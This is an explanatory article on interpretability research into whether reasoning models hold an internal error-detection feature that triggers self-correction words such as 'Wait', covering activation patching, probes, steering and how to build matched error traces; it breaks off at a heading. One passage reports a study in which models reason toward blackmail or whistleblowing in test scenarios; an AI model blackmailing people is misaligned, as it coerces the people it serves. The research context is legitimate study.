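# Error-detection features in reasoning models and how activation patching locates them

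## Self-correction in reasoning models and the claim of an error-detection feature

A reasoning model is a language model whose developers have trained it to write a long chain of thought before it gives an answer. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, study a well-known open example, DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in many written steps instead of answering at once. Some of those steps are wrong, and sometimes the model goes back and repairs them. An invented example of the pattern:

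> To get 17 × 24, split 24 into 20 and 4. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so the total is 398. Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, not 58. So the total is 340 + 68 = 408.

Reasoning models sometimes check their own work without being prompted. The check often opens with "Wait", "But" or "Actually", and words used this way are called self-correction tokens. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts errors into chains of thought and lets models continue from them, calls the behaviour mid-generation self-correction. The name distinguishes it from an older set-up in which a user asks the model, in a follow-up turn, to review what it wrote. Asking a model to check its work is not a reliable way to correct errors. In the *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026) experiments, telling a model to verify its own steps lowered its accuracy by 9.0 percentage points.

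Checking language such as "wait" does not always accompany the repair of a mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* distinguishes three outcomes after an error is inserted: the model openly corrects it, carries it through to a wrong answer, or reaches the right answer without ever mentioning it, a "silent bypass". Models can also use checking language when nothing is wrong. NYU Shanghai's *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* quotes R1 on "what's 1 + 1", where the chain of thought proposes a double-check in case the question is a trick and then brings up binary arithmetic. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, use the term "backtracking" for the broader habit of exploring an alternative after going some way down a path or reaching a candidate answer, which a model can do even when no step was wrong.

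Still, something inside the network connects the "58" in the multiplication above with the "Wait" several tokens later. Some researchers propose that a single internal feature detects the mistake and triggers the correction, and that an experimenter can find this feature at a particular layer. Judging this proposal requires a rough understanding of the network and of the two ways researchers examine it.

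### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time. At each token position it holds a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which passes up through a stack of layers (32 of them in the eight-billion-parameter model that Ward and colleagues examine). No layer wipes the vector clean. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result:

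vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream. One of the two added terms comes from attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head computes which positions to read from and what to pass on. The other term comes from MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), small networks that transform the vector at each position using only that vector. So within the network, only attention can carry information about "58" to a later position.

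After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials gives the probabilities of the next token. If the logit of "Wait" rises by 3 while all the others stay the same, its odds grow by a factor of e³, about 20, so a probability of 0.5% becomes roughly 9%. Experimenters like to measure logits because they can see a strong push towards "Wait" even where the model would still write something else.

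An activation is one of the model's internal vectors. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature, meaning a property the model represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the projection of an activation onto that direction gives the feature's strength. For example, if a feature in two dimensions has the direction (0.6, 0.8), it is strong in the activation (3, 4), whose projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and absent from the equally long activation (4, −3), whose projection is 0. Whether error detection corresponds to a single direction is an empirical question, since a network could just as well spread the relevant information over many directions.

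### Reading a signal and acting on it

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a step is correct, from a model's activations without changing them. In an intervention, researchers change an activation and record what happens to the output. One common form is activation steering, which *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes as adding or subtracting directions in activation space.

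The usual metric for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen error trace a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose a probe gives two error traces 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct traces 0.6 and 0.2. The error trace scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

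For a yes-or-no response, such as writing "Wait" or not, the corresponding measure is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A model that writes "Wait" after 84% of errors and 50% of correct steps has a d′ of about 1 − 0 = 1. A model that writes it after 50% of errors and 16% of correct steps also has a d′ of about 0 − (−1) = 1. The two models distinguish errors from correct steps equally well and differ only in how often they write the word. With normal distributions of equal spread, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports a d′ of 1.09 for revision markers in OLMo-3 RL-Zero, an open model, at the end of its reinforcement learning. Those markers also followed 37.8% of the error-free passages.

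Probe and intervention results can disagree, and for error signals they have disagreed in both directions. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained probes to tell wrong traces from right ones and reached an AUROC of 0.953 on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and 0.852 on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from the R1 family. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agree reached 0.823 on the smaller model and required five times as much generation. Yet four interventions failed, and the paper's subtitle calls the signal "diagnostic, not causal". That claim is slightly stronger than failed interventions can support, because an intervention may fail when its strength is wrong. Goodfire's *under the hood of a reasoning model* describes features on which steering R1 too strongly made it revert to its original behaviour, well before the output became incoherent.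 The result does establish that a high AUROC does not guarantee control.

Ward and colleagues computed a direction from the layer-10 activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a base model without reasoning training. Adding it during generation to the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning model built on that base, made the reasoning model backtrack more. The same direction was a poor probe for backtracking. It was present throughout ordinary text, including where no backtracking occurred, and was sometimes absent when the model backtracked. The researchers suspect that it is one of several heuristics the model combines. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "Wait" noticeably more often, though the effect was much smaller than the direction's. An increase in "Wait" after any steering intervention is therefore weak evidence until it is compared with such a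 control.

### The claim in three links

Applied to the multiplication example, the claim of an error-detection feature breaks down as follows.

1. Something in the activations registers the error, at "58" or soon after it.
2. That signal reaches the position from which the model begins its next step, here the full stop after "398".
3. At that position it raises the probability of a self-correction token.

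A probe that fires at "58" is evidence for the first link but not the other two. An intervention at the full stop that produces "Wait" is evidence for the third, and would be even if the inserted vector had nothing to do with errors in ordinary use. The second link has received the least direct study, partly because testing it requires tracing information from one position to another through the attention heads.

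The first link also leaves open what the signal represents. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* ties both detection and correction to a graded signal of confidence, which would be low after a mistake but presumably also during a hard, sound argument. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) applied detectors trained on reasoning errors to sets of factual statements, without further training. It found that part of what the detectors read "is closer to correctness than to any particular kind of reasoning". Low confidence, incorrectness and the model's detection of a mistake in the last step will often coincide, so an experiment has to distinguish them before its feature can be called an error detector.

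The three links do not guarantee a successful repair. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) inserted expressions of doubt into the reasoning of four instruction-tuned models (chat models without the special training of reasoning models) and compared 27,568 continuations. The inserted words measurably steered the models away from wrong paths. The paper concludes that self-correction failed mainly because the models did not monitor their own errors as they went, which would put the weak point near the first link. But even when the error was located for them, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems, so recovery was a separate difficulty. Reasoning models may well differ, since they write "Wait" unprompted much more often.

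### Four meanings of "localised"

Papers on error detection use "localised" in at least four senses. The location may be a layer, meaning a depth in the network, or a token position, such as the wrong number itself or the full stop before the next step. It may also be a direction in the residual stream, or the set of attention heads and MLPs that detect the error.

In activation patching, an experimenter might run the model on a trace with an error, record the whole residual-stream vector at the last token of layer 20, and insert it at the same place while the model runs on the error-free version. If "Wait" then becomes likely, the vector contains enough information to produce that word. Layer 20 may not have computed this information, because the residual stream carries forward whatever earlier layers wrote. The result also does not identify a direction, because the patch replaced several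 thousand numbers at once, or a particular attention head or MLP, because the vector is the sum of many components' outputs.

Which layer appears to detect errors depends on the method used. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* tested error detection and correction at each of a model's 32 layers. Detection was best at layer 14, but final-answer accuracy peaked at a different layer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found a readable signal concentrated 70–85% of the way up the network, whereas Ward and colleagues' steering worked best about a third of the way up. These two results come from different models and tasks, so they do not contradict each other. But a claim about "the layer where the model detects errors" means little unless it states what was done at that layer.

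Ward and colleagues got their most effective direction from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. It outperformed a direction taken from the backtracking tokens themselves, which fits a signal that builds up before the word "Wait". This does not show that the signal began at a mistake, because the researchers selected the passages for the backtracking that followed, not for an earlier error.

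### The weekend study and the checks ahead

The claim appears in its plainest form in an informal online forum post about a weekend's research on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its author presented the findings as preliminary, and they have not been peer reviewed. DeepSeek made this model by training an existing 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the output of R1, which Goodfire notes has 671 billion parameters. The study compared pairs of reasoning traces that differed in one altered number. It reported that most of the effect on self-correction tokens was already present at layer 20, and that a single direction there accounted for most of that. The model interrupted sound reasoning when this direction was held at a high value and passed over mistakes when it was held low. The direction was also active at the wrong number itself, and sometimes after errors that the model never corrected, which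 is the main reason for calling it a detector and not merely a trigger for "Wait". Because the evidence comes from one person working on one model, the claim is best treated as a well-stated hypothesis with some evidence behind it.

Before testing that hypothesis, an experimenter has to build suitable pairs of traces and settle what the word "Wait" can measure. The claim then has five checks to pass:

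1. Patching a layer has to carry the tendency to self-correct from the error trace into the error-free one.
2. A single direction at that layer has to account for most of the effect, both on the next token and in longer generation.
3. The site has to be necessary, so that self-correction fails without it even when the rest of the network is intact.
4. The feature has to respond to errors, and not to any inconsistency or surprising token.
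5. It has to be separable from the act of correcting, which means that it should also be active after errors that the model leaves uncorrected.

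## Building pairs of reasoning traces that differ by one error

Activation patching inserts a vector from one run at the same token position in another, so that position must play the same role in both traces. If one trace has an extra word, position 40 may hold the full stop in one run and the word "total" in the other. The patch then mixes the effect of an error with the effect of reaching the end of a sentence. The experimenter therefore needs two traces of equal length that share every token except the error.

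The choice of pair also limits what a patch can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching traces only the difference between the two inputs. In their example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that respond differently to the two people, but misses those that work the same way for both, such as any that make the answer a country. Similarly, suppose the model computes the correct total internally and compares it with the written one. The internal total is identical in both runs, so patching will show where the result of the comparison appears, but not where the model holds the internal total.

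Where activation patching appears to locate a computation can depend on how the experimenter alters the input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. When they added random noise to the tokens naming the subject, the effect of patching the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped the subject for a similar one of equal length, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the peak largely disappeared. They recommend the swap because noise may push the network into states that ordinary text does not produce. Changing a number in a reasoning trace is also a swap, but the result is less natural than a prompt about the Colosseum because it contains a deliberate error.

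### The weekend study's recipe

The weekend study built its pairs as follows.

1. The author had the model write chains of thought for problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics.
2. The author cut each chain at a natural break, such as a full stop or line break, about halfway through.
3. One copy of the cut chain stayed as it was. This is the error-free trace.
4. In the other copy, the author changed the last number to an arbitrary different one. This is the error trace.
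5. The author ran the model on both and compared the logits of "Wait", "But", "Actually" and similar tokens at the final position, keeping the pair only if the average difference exceeded 3.

Ending the trace at a natural break matters because the model is about to begin a new step, where "Wait" would be a grammatical continuation. Changing the last number puts the error close to the point of measurement, with no later number that could be inconsistent with it.

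The procedure produced about 49,000 pairs, of which about 21,000 (reported as 44%) passed the filter. Because MATH contains only 12,500 problems, many pairs must share a problem with other pairs, so the effective sample is smaller than the count suggests.

### One pair in full

Suppose the model has correctly written the following (an invented example), and then goes on to use the result:

> To get 17 × 24, split 24 into 20 and 4. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the total is 408.

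Cutting after the final full stop gives the error-free trace. The last number is 408, so the recipe changes it to, say, 418:

> To get 17 × 24, split 24 into 20 and 4. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the total is 418.

Both numbers have three digits, so the traces have the same number of tokens whether the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits or groups of three. Since each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, the two runs have identical activations before the altered token and can differ at every position from that token on.

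Now suppose that the self-correction tokens have an average logit of 1.2 at the end of the error-free trace and 5.6 at the end of the error trace. The gap is 4.4, so the pair passes the filter. Other edits to the same passage would work less well:

| Edit | What the text now contains | Consequence for patching |
|---|---|---|
| 408 → 418 | A wrong sum at the end | The traces line up |
| 408 → 1408 | A wrong sum with an extra digit | The full stop moves one position |
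| 68 → 58 only | A wrong product, then a total that does not follow from it | Two faults, although the total is right |
| 68 → 58 and 408 → 398 | One wrong product, carried into the total | The traces line up but differ in two places |

### What the filter removes

It is hard to avoid filtering out pairs whose outputs barely differ, because a patch's effect is usually expressed as a share of the gap between the two runs. If a patch shifts the output by 0.05 by chance, that is about 1% of a gap of 4.4 but half of a gap of 0.1. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a patching study of how models count letters, has a similar rule and keeps only pairs whose outputs differ by more than 0.5 on its measure.

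The weekend study's filter selects pairs by the behaviour that the study sets out to explain. It keeps only pairs in which the altered number makes the model much more likely to write "Wait". The results therefore describe errors that the model reacts to, and do not show what happens inside the model after other errors.

Some rejected pairs contain a real error that the model passes over. In others, the edit probably created no error worth correcting, for instance because the last number was a step label. If 20 of every 100 edits are harmless in this way and all 44 surviving pairs contain real errors, the model reacted strongly to 44 of 80 errors, or 55%, so the 44% pass rate cannot serve as a detection rate.

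One could separate the two groups by reading the edited traces. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes such a check. The researchers changed numbers automatically, then removed invalid items by hand, including those in which the program had altered a step number. This check depends only on the text, so it does not favour errors that the model notices.

The weekend study describes its threshold of 3 as somewhat arbitrary and reports that a few other thresholds did not significantly change the direction found. This suggests that the exact threshold matters little, but selection may still affect the result because any such threshold favours pairs with larger reactions. A stronger test would compute a direction from genuine errors with a gap near zero and compare it with the original.

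### Other ways to make the pairs

Templates offer the most control. The experimenter writes a fixed sentence with slots for numbers, as in the arithmetic prompts of *The Validation Gap* (2025), and knows in advance where the error will be and what the right answer is. All the traces can have the same length. However, a long chain of thought rarely resembles a template, and a mechanism found on short sums may not be the one the model uses in free reasoning.

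A second language model can write more varied errors. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had Llama 3.1 405B alter the first 100 tokens of a solution, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division. Another edit turns "60% of $5" into "60% more than $5", which adds a word, so the tokens of the two traces no longer line up. The prompt in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) specifies exactly one subtle error, with all other steps left identical. Yet in its worked example, two oranges at $3 each come to $5, and the next line becomes $8 + $5 = $13, so one mistake changes three numbers. An experimenter who wants to patch such pairs has to compare them token by token and discard many.

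Alternatively, the experimenter can sample many solutions to one problem and pair a correct trace with a wrong one. The model generated both traces in full, so the error is not artificial. But the traces soon diverge, so position 200 in one has no counterpart in the other. The experimenter can still use them to train a probe or to compare average activations, although the comparison includes differences in length and method as well as the error.

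As a compromise for future work, Silver and colleagues suggest choosing a wrong continuation to which the model assigns a high probability. For the total above, the experimenter would insert the most probable wrong digit. This keeps the pair aligned and introduces an error that the model could plausibly have made. They could not do this themselves because they used the models through online services that did not show token probabilities. Anyone who can patch a model's activations has those probabilities, so this method seems preferable to an arbitrary change.

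### Edited errors and the model's own

However well the traces line up, an edited trace contains a number that the model did not write. The model may have assigned that number a very low probability, so it could be reacting to an unlikely token rather than to an error. The text after the edit is also frozen. The model wrote that text after seeing the right number, but if it had made the mistake itself, it might have changed course within a few words. The weekend study notes that the frozen tokens may block effects that the error signal would normally have, and therefore uses unedited traces to study errors that go uncorrected.

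In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how much the effect of inserted text depends on its origin. They call an insertion "on-policy" if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and "off-policy" otherwise. In their main experiment, they took scenarios in which models reason their way towards blackmail or whistleblowing, and inserted sentences that express doubt, propose an alternative or raise an ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains of thought had little effect on the final decision. To get on-policy versions, the researchers had the model generate many candidates at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing.

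On MATH problems, which are closer to the present case, the results were mixed. Handwritten insertions left the next stretch of reasoning unaffected in 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for resampled ones, and changed the plan more often (64.7% against 55.1%). But resampled sentences had a slightly higher average effect size, at 3.84 against 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. The main experiment inserted doubts and alternatives rather than mistakes, so it is only indirect evidence about wrong numbers. Macar and colleagues do warn that artificial edits can trigger error correction, which would inflate the behaviour that a study of self-correction measures.

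Silver and colleagues tested how models respond to actual errors. QwQ 32B Preview, an early reasoning model, solves 95.2% of the school word problems in the GSM8K dataset when its reasoning is left unaltered. It solved 66.4% with an error planted in its own opening, but only 24.0% with an error planted in another model's opening. The researchers attribute the drop to style, because QwQ often didn't begin its usual self-checking after an unfamiliar opening. R1 hardly differed between the two conditions (89.3% and 87.0%). The weekend study avoids the problem of a foreign style by using the tested model's own traces. However, Llama wrote the errors in both of Silver and colleagues' conditions, and they caution that such errors may be easier to catch than a model's own.

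Using only natural errors has two drawbacks. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inject errors because they found that mistakes followed by a repair are rare in ordinary output. Uncorrected natural errors are also ambiguous, as Tsui (2025) argues in *Self-Correction Bench*, because the model may have failed to notice the mistake or may not know the right answer.

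Tsui separates these possibilities by placing the same error either in the model's own answer or in the user's message. On GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the right answer 59.9% of the time when the error was in its own answer and 69.2% when it was in the user's message. Since the error is identical, the gap must come from something other than missing knowledge. Tsui also tested models on errors they had made and left uncorrected, and they caught only 4.3–10.8% of these when the errors were presented as someone else's. They could have missed the rest through either ignorance or inattention. Injecting errors therefore makes it easier to isolate the cause of a failure, but it provides little evidence of how often models miss their own mistakes in normal use.

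The model might also write "Wait" because it recognises the tampering. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four reasoning models on traces with inserted, deleted or paraphrased steps. When warned that the trace might have been modified, the models were generally only modestly better than chance at detecting whether it had been. Without the warning, they performed at chance. However, none of the edits was a wrong number, and a model's failure to report tampering is weak evidence about its internal state. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced earlier turns of conversations and found that several models could identify a replaced turn when asked. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an AUROC of 0.80. When simply continuing the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement. An openly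 stated suspicion of tampering is therefore unlikely to explain "Wait", but an unstated reaction to foreign text still could.

### Checks before patching

Most of these problems are easy to catch before patching begins. An experimenter should confirm the following for each pair, or for a random sample when a check requires reading the traces.

- **Alignment.** Both traces have the same number of tokens and the same final token, and they differ only where intended.
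- **A sound original.** The error-free trace really is free of errors up to the cut. The weekend study's recipe has no such step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* starts only from questions that the model answered correctly, which helps, though a right answer can follow from a flawed step.
- **A real error.** The new number is wrong in its context and matters to the solution.
- **No second fault.** If the trace continues "408, which is divisible by 8", changing the total to 418 makes that remark false as well.
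- **Identical early activations.** The two runs match at every position before the edit, apart from rounding. A mismatch means that the traces or the code are misaligned.
- **Recorded surprise.** The experimenter notes how probable the model considered the original and the altered number, so that later analysis can compare likely errors with unlikely ones.
- **Rejected pairs.** The experimenter keeps the pairs that fail the filter and reports how large their gaps were.
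- **Separate problems.** The pairs used to find a direction and the pairs used to test it come from different problems. Otherwise a direction could succeed by picking up features of particular problems.

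## What the word "Wait" measures

To compare two runs, an experimenter has to reduce each to one number, usually the logit of self-correction tokens such as "Wait" at the end of the cut trace. This number takes little compute and is sensitive to small changes, but it measures error detection only if the model writes "Wait" because it has detected an error.

### Combining several words into one number

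A model can open a revision with any of several words, so the experimenter has to combine their logits. The weekend study averaged them. Suppose the logits at the end of the 408 and 418 traces were as follows (invented values):

| Token | Error-free trace (408) | Error trace (418) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| "But" | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| "Actually" | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
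| Average | 1.2 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

The average gives every word equal weight, including words that the model hardly ever uses. The experimenter can instead sum the exponentiated logits, which gives about 13 for the error-free trace and 3,250 for the error trace. If all other logits stay the same, the odds that the next token is one of these three words are about 250 times higher in the error trace. The gap of 4.4 in the average corresponds to a factor of only e⁴·⁴, about 81, because the less likely words pull the gap down.

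Neither number is reliable on its own, because adding 4 to every logit in the vocabulary raises the average for these three words by 4 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the average logit of words that continue the reasoning, such as "So" and "Therefore", cancels any such shift. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for using those words as the contrast. It reports the probability of each word after a paragraph break in chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. "Therefore" averaged 4.14% in chains that reached the right answer and 1.60% in those that did not, while "Wait" averaged 15.40% and 25.75%, respectively.

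The logit's main advantage is that it takes little compute to measure. Patching each of 32 layers in 1,000 pairs takes 32,000 runs, and each run gives its logits in one pass through the network. Generating 300 tokens after every patch would take 9.6 million passes. A logit also varies smoothly with the activations, so the experimenter can compute its gradient.

The right words to measure depend on the model. For QwQ-32B, "Alternatively" separated correct from incorrect chains best in Hwang and colleagues' data (7.81% against 17.75%), and "Wait" is not among the words they list. *Inherited, Not Invented* reports that NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B opens sentences with "but" 98.3 times per thousand tokens and with "perhaps" 28.1 times, while it writes "wait" only 0.2 times. Measuring only "Wait" in this model would miss nearly all of its hesitation. It seems sensible to choose the words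 after reading a sample of the model's own corrections.

### Counting the word after planted errors

*Inherited, Not Invented* tested how well revision markers such as "wait" track errors. For each problem, the model continued a passage of correct steps and a copy of that passage with one arithmetic error. The test recorded whether a revision marker appeared within two sentences. The main count included a long list of markers, such as "wait", "hmm", "actually", "but" and "let me check", and a separate count included only "wait".

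They report d′ together with a second quantity, the criterion:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The criterion measures how readily the model writes a marker at all, and a lower value means it does so more readily. The two example models in the introduction both have a d′ of 1, but the criterion is −0.5 for the one that writes "Wait" more often and 0.5 for the other.

The researchers ran the test at successive points in the training of OLMo-3. Reinforcement learning starts directly from the base model in the RL-Zero version, but in the Think version it follows fine-tuning on worked examples and on preferences between answers.

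| Training run | Markers counted | d′, start → end | Criterion, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Zero, 7B | Any | 0.57 → 1.09 | 0.11 → −0.24 |
| RL-Zero, 7B | "wait" only | 0.77 → 1.29 | 0.46 → 0.01 |
| Think, 7B | Any | 0.82 → 1.02 | −0.14 → −0.19 |
| Think, 32B | Any | 0.97 → 0.86 | −0.20 → −0.05 |

The assumption behind the logit therefore holds in part. Over the RL-Zero run, the share of errors followed by "wait" rose from 47.1% to 73.7%, while the share of error-free passages followed by it rose only from 19.9% to 25.4%. The researchers had predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors, but the connection grew stronger. In the RL-Zero model, "wait" alone also separated errors from correct steps somewhat better than the long list did, perhaps because a word like "but" has many other uses. Adding words to the group catches more corrections but may make the measure less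 precise.

Even so, a "wait" in ordinary reasoning is weak evidence of a mistake. Half of the test passages contained an error, so about 74% of the occurrences of "wait" at the end of training followed one. If only 5% of steps contained an error and the same two rates held, "wait" would follow an error in 0.05 × 73.7% = 3.7% of steps and a correct step in 0.95 × 25.4% = 24.1%. Only about 13% of the occurrences would then follow an error.

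Evidence from unedited reasoning supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to find self-corrections and sort them by what came before. They call a correction reactive if it follows an explicit contradiction or failed check, and proactive if the model questions a step without any visible error. On average across four reasoning models, only 24.4% of the proactive doubts were about a line of reasoning that was wrong. The figure was 37.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model in the weekend study, and 15.8% for Qwen3-14B. Kim and colleagues argue that these doubts are still useful, since a purely reactive model has nothing to respond to when an error is hidden.

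The difference between d′ and the criterion also matters for interventions. If changing an activation makes the model write "Wait" more often, and the increase in z units is about the same after errors and after correct steps, then only the criterion has moved. The model has become more hesitant but no better at telling errors from correct steps. Someone looking only at error-free traces could easily mistake this for an error signal, so it is worth running every intervention on both versions of each pair.

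### Where the word comes from

*Inherited, Not Invented* found little evidence that reinforcement learning teaches a model to write "wait" because checking its work earns rewards. It examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs from base models that did not use the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. One of the trained models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, solved 91.4% of the problems and wrote the word 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens.

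Models usually learned to write "wait" from their training text. Of 14 models that did not use the word before developers fine-tuned them on reasoning traces, 13 used it afterward. OLMo-3 almost never wrote it during its initial training on general text, but wrote it 4.03 times per thousand tokens after a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Tsui found a matching difference between training sets. The median example has no correction markers in several ordinary instruction datasets, but has 30 in one large set of reasoning traces and 170 in another.

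These comparisons are observational, since the models differ in much besides their training text. The researchers also ran an experiment in which they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait,", after which the model wrote the word 7.52 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear once in about 3 million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, so this small model, at least, did not need the word to improve. A control run with a higher length limit gave nearly the same result, so shorter answers alone do not explain why the word disappeared.

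The weekend study's model learned from R1's output, so it probably picked up "Wait" by imitation. The word may still be meaningful, if R1 used it in the right places and the smaller model learned where those are. But the link between an internal error signal and this particular word comes from the training text, so a model trained on other text might detect the same errors and respond with different words, or with no special word.

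A model's use of "wait" can also change during training. Three stages of OLMo-3 RL-Zero all solved one problem in solutions of broadly similar length, but the count of "wait" rose from 10 to 16 to 36. The base model used the word to question a result ("Wait, is that correct?"), while the final model used it to restate a fact that was not in doubt ("Wait, 2 is 2/1.").

### Before and after the answer becomes likely

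A model can write "Wait" while it is still working out the answer or when it is checking an answer it already has. Hwang and colleagues separated these uses by tracking the probability of the right answer through the chain of thought. They cut the chain at many positions, prompted the model for its answer at each one, and multiplied the probabilities of the correct digits. If the answer is 408 and the digits 4, 0 and 8 have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the digits before it, the answer has a probability of about 0.65.

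In chains that reached the right answer, this probability often jumped suddenly. The researchers placed the jump at the point where the average of the next four measurements most exceeded the average of the previous four. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". A typical recall is "Wait, but let me double-check", written when the model would already answer correctly.

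Both models learned to write "Wait" from R1's traces, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B trained on about 800,000 examples and s1.1-32B on about 1,000. The s1.1 model wrote roughly one and a half times as many rethinks in the chains it solved, but a rethink in the DeepSeek model was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the answer's probability. Models that write "Wait" at similar rates can therefore differ greatly in how often a large rise follows it.

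Hwang and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational, and the categories do not refer to errors. A rethink may follow a sound step that doesn't help solve the problem. They also compared correct with incorrect chains. Incorrect chains presumably come from harder problems on average, and that alone could explain some of the extra "Wait".

Another test suppressed the words most associated with wrong answers, which for R1-32B were "Wait", "Alternatively", "But", "In" and "If". Average accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B, but did not fall for s1.1-32B. The models could evidently reach most of their answers without the suppressed words.

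In a patching experiment, a trace cut halfway through may end before or after the jump, depending on the problem. The model may react differently to an error planted in a result it had already settled on than to one planted in the middle of a search. Experimenters can analyze the two cases separately if they record the probability of the right answer at the cut in the error-free trace.

### What happens when an experimenter inserts "Wait"

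Researchers have inserted "Wait" into models' text to test its effect, and two of their results seem to conflict. Tsui appended the word to answers with an error planted in the model's own turn. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 11.7% of cases without the added word and 86.8% with it, averaged over three datasets. With thinking mode on and no added word, it reached 84.3%. But *Inherited, Not Invented* reports that "Wait," led to no more changed values than the neutral word "Next,". The difference in OLMo-3 RL-Zero was −1.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.5 to 2.0).

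Tsui's insertions followed an error, while the other researchers inserted their words after a correct step from which the model had continued without revising anything. A model that rechecks a correct step should keep its value. "Wait" could therefore prompt a check in both experiments but change the value only where it was wrong.

The null result is weak evidence because the researchers used an unreliable automatic detector to decide whether a value had changed. When they checked 50 of the windows it had flagged, a separate language model confirmed a change in only 5. The detector also missed all 19 of the genuine changes it was tested on. The paper therefore calls the null result uninformative and the insertion test inconclusive.

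Language models judging the same experiment gave a different result. According to the main judge, the final OLMo-3 RL-Zero model revised a correct step in 20.8% of continuations after "Wait," and 5.5% after "Next," (a gap of 15.3 points). A second judge put the gap at 6.2 points. The two judges agree on the direction of the effect, but its size is unknown because the main judge recognised only 26.8% of the revisions that a human panel identified in a sample. The gap was larger, at 36.2 points, in the Qwen2.5-32B base model, which never produces the word spontaneously. Perhaps "Wait" leads models to reconsider a step because reconsideration tends to follow the word in ordinary text.

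Kim and colleagues got a similar effect from short expressions of doubt. They cut off incorrect solutions by two Qwen3 base models at various points and added phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." About 15% of the solutions then reached the right answer, although the phrase gave no hint of what was wrong. As a control, they let the models resume from the same point with no phrase added. Almost none of these control runs recovered when cut 90% of the way through, so a fresh attempt at the ending does not explain the effect.

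These results complicate the proposal that an internal feature detects the error and then triggers "Wait". If inserting the word is enough to start a successful check, the model may find some errors only after writing it. But if the logit of "Wait" is higher after 418 than after 408 in matched traces, the activations already differ in a way that affects "Wait" before the model writes it. That difference might reflect how unlikely the number is rather than an error signal, but it cannot come from a check that starts only after "Wait".

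Models also seem to have a route to correction that has little to do with the word "Wait". Tsui computed a direction by averaging the difference between a model's activations for an error in its own answer and for the same error in the user's message. Subtracting one to five times this direction at layer 13, at the last token of the error, made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correct more of their own errors. Appending "Wait" moved the activations the same way by only 0.09 and 0.01 times the direction's length, yet it also improved correction in both models. An experimenter who measures only the logit of "Wait" might therefore miss a site that influences correction in another way.

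### What the model represents just before "Wait"

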